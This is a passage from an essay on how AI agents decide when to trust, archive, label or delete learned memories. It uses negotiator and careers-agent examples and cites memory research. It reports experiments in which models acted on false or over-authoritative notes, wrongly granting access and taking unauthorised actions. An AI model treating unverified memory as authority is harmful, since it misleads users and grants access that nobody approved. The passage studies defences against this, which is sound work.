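Some lessons work by preventing harm. Suppose 2% of suppliers go bankrupt during a contract, and following the lesson "Check the supplier's accounts before signing" cuts that to 1%. By the same formula, the negotiator would need about 2,300 contracts with the check and 2,300 without it to detect the difference. Fifty contracts in a row without a bankruptcy would be weak evidence that the check works, because that happens 61% of the time if it works and 36% if it does nothing. An agent that started with even odds would end up only 62% sure that the check works.

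Meanwhile, the delay from the check is visible on every contract, so a ledger may record only that delay. Companies make the same mistake with people. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* argues that they reward those who fix problems over those who prevent them. It quotes an interviewee who said, "Nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened," which is also the title of Repenning and Sterman (2001).

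Other decisions come up only once. The furniture maker may sell its only factory, and there will be no second sale to test what the agent learned from the first. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, discuss how organisations learn from rare events by examining each one more fully and by simulating others that could have happened. As well as the final price, the negotiator could record how close the buyer came to walking away. But March and colleagues warn that such methods don't guarantee that people will agree on what the event meant.

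If the agent always follows a lesson, it can't compare outcomes with and without it. Randomly withholding the lesson would allow that comparison, but sometimes withholding it would be wrong, as with the warning about next week's legal deadline.

### When the market or the model changes first

Conditions can change before the agent has enough evidence to confirm a lesson. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) studies memories that let an agent answer in one step a question that would otherwise take several. The facts behind each memory change at random, and the agent trusts a memory only after enough verified results. For a good memory, this takes about ln(1/δ)/KL results, where δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad memory and KL measures how much one result reveals on average.

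Suppose the negotiator wants to distinguish a lesson that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time, with δ = 5%. KL is 0.0201, so the negotiator needs 3.00/0.0201 ≈ 149 results, which take 5.7 years to collect at 26 contracts a year. The table gives a larger number of results mainly because there the agent must also measure the success rate without the lesson.

If the market changes every three years on average, and each change makes old evidence useless, only e^(−5.7/3) ≈ 15% of contracts will come after the agent has confirmed the lesson for current conditions. If outcomes also arrive two years late, the share falls to e^(−7.7/3) ≈ 8%. An agent with ten cases a week and prompt outcomes would reach 91%.

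Zhou and colleagues prove that when δ is very small, no equally safe method can do much better in their model. The proof assumes that the agent has a verifier and judges each memory only by its own results. An agent that borrows evidence from elsewhere may therefore do better.

Confirmed lessons can also go out of date without the ledger showing it. Suppose a lesson's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%. Failures become five times as likely, while successes become only about a fifth less likely, so one failure should count as much as about seven successes. Zhou and colleagues used questions about changing facts to test two counters that give failures and successes equal weight. The counters left about half of 156 outdated memories in use, compared with 2% for a rule with the right weights.

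A new model can make a lesson unnecessary before the agent has finished testing it. Ye and colleagues' agent, using GPT-5-mini and no memory, completed 55.3% of 684 WebArena tasks. An older agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the ReasoningBank memory system had reached 53.9%. The software around the model had also changed, so the new model may not be the only cause of the improvement.

### Using, keeping and deleting

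If evidence may never come, the agent has to decide whether to use a lesson by weighing the possible gain against the possible loss. The earlier threshold was p = h/(g + h), where p is the probability that the lesson is sound, g is the gain if it is, and h is the loss if it isn't. For the two-year term, g was 2% and h was 6%, so the threshold was 75%.

Deletion needs a different threshold. Behnam and Wang point out that an agent can still delete a bad memory that it has kept, whereas deleting a good memory also removes any chance of discovering that it was good. Suppose the agent would otherwise use the lesson in H future cases and will review the decision after τ cases. Wrongly deleting the lesson loses g in all H cases, while wrongly keeping it in use loses h in only τ of them. Deletion is better on average when pgH < (1 − p)hτ. If λ = H/τ, this becomes

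p < h/(λg + h).

If the negotiator expects to use the lesson in 130 more contracts and reviews it every 6.5 contracts (about three months), λ is 20. The negotiator should then delete the lesson only if it is less than 6/(40 + 6) = 13% sure that the lesson is sound.

Behnam and Wang derive a similar rule for an estimated effect with a standard error. With λ = 20, their rule deletes a memory only if the estimate is more than about 1.16 standard errors below zero. If the standard error is 2%, the rule keeps a memory with an estimated loss of 2% but deletes one with an estimated loss of 3%. A memory with no comparison has an infinite standard error, so the agent keeps it. In their tests with λ = 10, 5.2% of the deleted memories were needed, down from 9.0% without this caution. They still don't offer the rule as a complete policy, because their estimates carried over poorly to new questions.

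Their argument is weaker for slow outcomes. An agent can remove a lesson from its store, but it can't cancel a contract it has already signed or undo a client's resignation. The argument also assumes the next review will be better informed than this one. If no evidence will arrive while the lesson still matters, there is no reason to expect a better decision later. In effect τ equals H, so λ is 1 and the threshold returns to 75%.

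The agent can avoid most of this difficulty by keeping a lesson without using it. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a store whose records can be provisional, active, summarised or archived. Normal retrieval returns only the active and summarised ones. In VS Code, a program for writing software, asking the agent to forget a memory held online lowers the memory's rating instead of permanently deleting it. The negotiator could likewise archive the two-year-term lesson while it is less than 75% sure of it, and restore the lesson if better evidence appears. Lessons take up little storage, so the main reasons to delete one are privacy and a client's request. But the agent gets no new evidence about a lesson while it is archived, so it should occasionally try the lesson at random where a mistake would do little harm.

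### Labels and narrower wording

If an agent keeps using an unconfirmed lesson, the stored text should state how uncertain the lesson is. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false note about a user called Alice and asked them to decide on access requests. When the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it said that she was "probably" one, two models granted none and the others granted 24% to 40%. When it said that nobody had verified the claim, wrongful grants fell to 1% or less.

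A separate "unverified" label worked less reliably. In a related test, it cut wrongful grants from 77% to 18% with one model and made no difference with two others. When the note was true, the label also led one model to pass 74% of its decisions to somebody else unnecessarily. These were mostly older models, and newer ones may handle labels better.

Doubts can also disappear when a model rewrites its memories. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims gained authority their sources didn't justify, such as when an assistant's suggestion was recorded as the user's decision. When the system stored a label based on each claim's source, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

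Those labels recorded who made a claim, but an agent could use similar ones to record whether a lesson has been tested. It should also state the doubt in the lesson itself: "In one contract, offering a two-year term may have lowered the price. Nobody knows yet how that contract turned out."

Narrowing a lesson limits the damage it can do and can also make it easier to test. Suppose a lesson raises success from 50% to 70% for the quarter of clients who work at large companies, and does nothing for the rest. Across all clients the rise is 5 points, which takes six years to detect at ten cases a week. Among clients at large companies, the agent needs only 90 cases with the lesson and 90 without, which takes about 17 months. But if the lesson actually adds 5 points for everyone, testing it only on these clients would take 24 years instead of six. The agent should therefore narrow a lesson when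 it has a specific reason to expect the lesson to work better for some clients than for others, and not just because the lesson is unconfirmed.

### Expiry dates

Automatic expiry removes old lessons without anyone having to judge them. GitHub (2026) announced that memories in Copilot, its coding assistant, would expire after 28 days. According to GitHub's documentation, this applies to unused memories, and the timer may restart when Copilot successfully checks and uses one. Copilot can check a stored fact about a program against the current code, but the bracket negotiator has nothing comparable to check against.

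*Caching for the Future* (2026) gives procedures a default lifetime of 10 days and facts 45 days when a model can't classify them. Both limits are far too short for the lesson about two-year terms. Its expiry date should be counted from when its outcomes are due, with extra time for late reports. A major change in the market or the model should trigger an earlier review.

An agent can ask the user about an expired note instead of deleting it. *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts* (2026) tested whether models would act on a dated note or first ask the user to confirm it. In the main tests, the models asked about all 30 notes that had explicitly expired and acted on all 30 written the same day. Mistral Small 3.2, which the researchers excluded from those tests, asked about only 12 of the 30 expired notes. The careers agent could ask a client whether their employer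 still allows transfers, but a client can't confirm that a general lesson works.

### Evidence from other clients, trials and experts

Pooling cases across agents is the most direct remedy for having too few. Ten agents that each handle ten cases a week could finish the six-year test in about seven months, plus the wait for outcomes. They would need to use the same wording, choose at random when to use it, and measure success the same way.

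Programming agents can already benefit from shared lessons. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent lessons from other kinds of programming work. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.0%, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Larger pools of lessons helped more, and one model's lessons could help another. But sharing a lesson's text doesn't confirm that the lesson works. Agents must also share results, such as the number of cases with and without the lesson and how many of each succeeded. These counts reveal much less about clients than transcripts do. GitHub protects privacy by using what Copilot learns about a code repository only within that repository.

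A pooled average may not apply to every client. Suppose a lesson adds 5 points on average, but its effect varies between clients with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the lesson harms 27% of clients even though the average is correct.

A published trial can supply far more evidence than an agent's own cases. Suppose a trial with 400 people in each arm found that a piece of advice raised success by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.5. The careers agent has 20 clients in each arm and finds a loss of 5 points, with a standard error of 16. Weighting each estimate by one over its squared standard error gives a combined gain of 9.3 points, so the agent's own result should barely change its view of the advice. If the agent thinks the effect on its own clients could differ from the trial's by a standard deviation of 8 points, it should give the trial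 less weight, and the combined estimate falls to 6.6.

Expert review suits rare harms and single decisions, because the agent can learn little about them from its own cases. Suppose checking a supplier's accounts costs 0.1% of the contract's value, and the supplier's bankruptcy would lose 40%. The check is worth making if it lowers the risk of bankruptcy by more than 0.1/40, or a quarter of a percentage point. A credit specialist with records from thousands of suppliers can judge whether it does, while the negotiator would need 4,600 contracts to detect even a one-point reduction. The specialist's records matter more than their confidence, because the outcomes experts see are also delayed and have mixed causes.

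### Keeping the case instead of the rule

The agent can also store what happened without turning it into a general rule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, show why this may be safer. They took 19 grid puzzles, based on the ARC-AGI reasoning test, that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its stored lessons after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

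The size of that loss is uncertain, because the researchers had selected puzzles the model solved, and a model doesn't solve the same puzzle every time. They also ran a larger test ten times, on 33 puzzles the model could solve without memory in at least one run. Average success fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, and the model then failed 13 of the puzzles in every run.

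Another experiment separated the parts of the update process by giving the same model the same material in the same order, but with different limits on how it could change its memory.

| What the agent did after each new case | Later accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote its stored lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons while seeing the old ones, without rewriting | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons, without rewriting | 64.0% |
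| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the cases and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Past cases also did well on other tasks. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini completed 54% of household tasks without memory, 90% with all its past cases, and 58% to 85% with different kinds of written lessons. But lessons sometimes did better. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with one kind of lesson and at most 70% with past cases.

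Lessons seem more useful than raw logs when the new task differs from the old ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, raw logs from other kinds of programming work raised the average score to 53.4%, while general lessons raised it to 56.0%. The logs also lowered scores on two of the six benchmarks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), an overview, reports that raw logs can do harm where general lessons don't, mostly on tasks the agent couldn't already solve. It adds that simply accumulating past material can match or beat specialised memory methods.

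A raw negotiation transcript can also bias the agent, because agents tend to copy stored cases closely. If the negotiator in the transcript offered a two-year term, the agent may offer one again, even though it won't know for two years whether that case was worth copying. The agent could archive the transcript as evidence, if the client permits, and write or revise lessons from the original cases instead of from earlier lessons. Zhang and colleagues concede that an agent can't rely on raw cases forever, because they accumulate without limit.

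### Acting without confirmation

StepLearn, a system by Zhao and colleagues, hides candidate lessons from the acting model until later episodes have supported them. Ye and colleagues call memories without proper validation "unverified hypotheses" and want people to be able to step in before such memories cause failures. Their results give some support for caution, since their agent did worse with memory than without it on WebArena's shuffled tasks.

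But StepLearn can test a lesson within a few short episodes. If a sound lesson would raise the careers agent's success rate from 50% to 55%, withholding it throughout the six years in the table would mean about 156 fewer successes. Using it at random in half the cases would mean about 78 fewer. Without the lesson, the agent falls back on the model's usual behaviour, and perhaps nobody has confirmed that this works for its clients either.

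The strict view is therefore right for some lessons and too cautious for others. Suppose the agent is 60% sure of both its delivery lesson and its two-year-term lesson. Asking about delivery dates before price can do about as much good as harm, so the threshold is 50% and the agent should ask. The threshold for the two-year term is 75%, so the agent should offer it only in a small trial.

The careers agent has another option, because its client makes the final decision. It can suggest asking for a different role, say that it doesn't know how often this works, and ask how the client's manager has reacted to such requests before.
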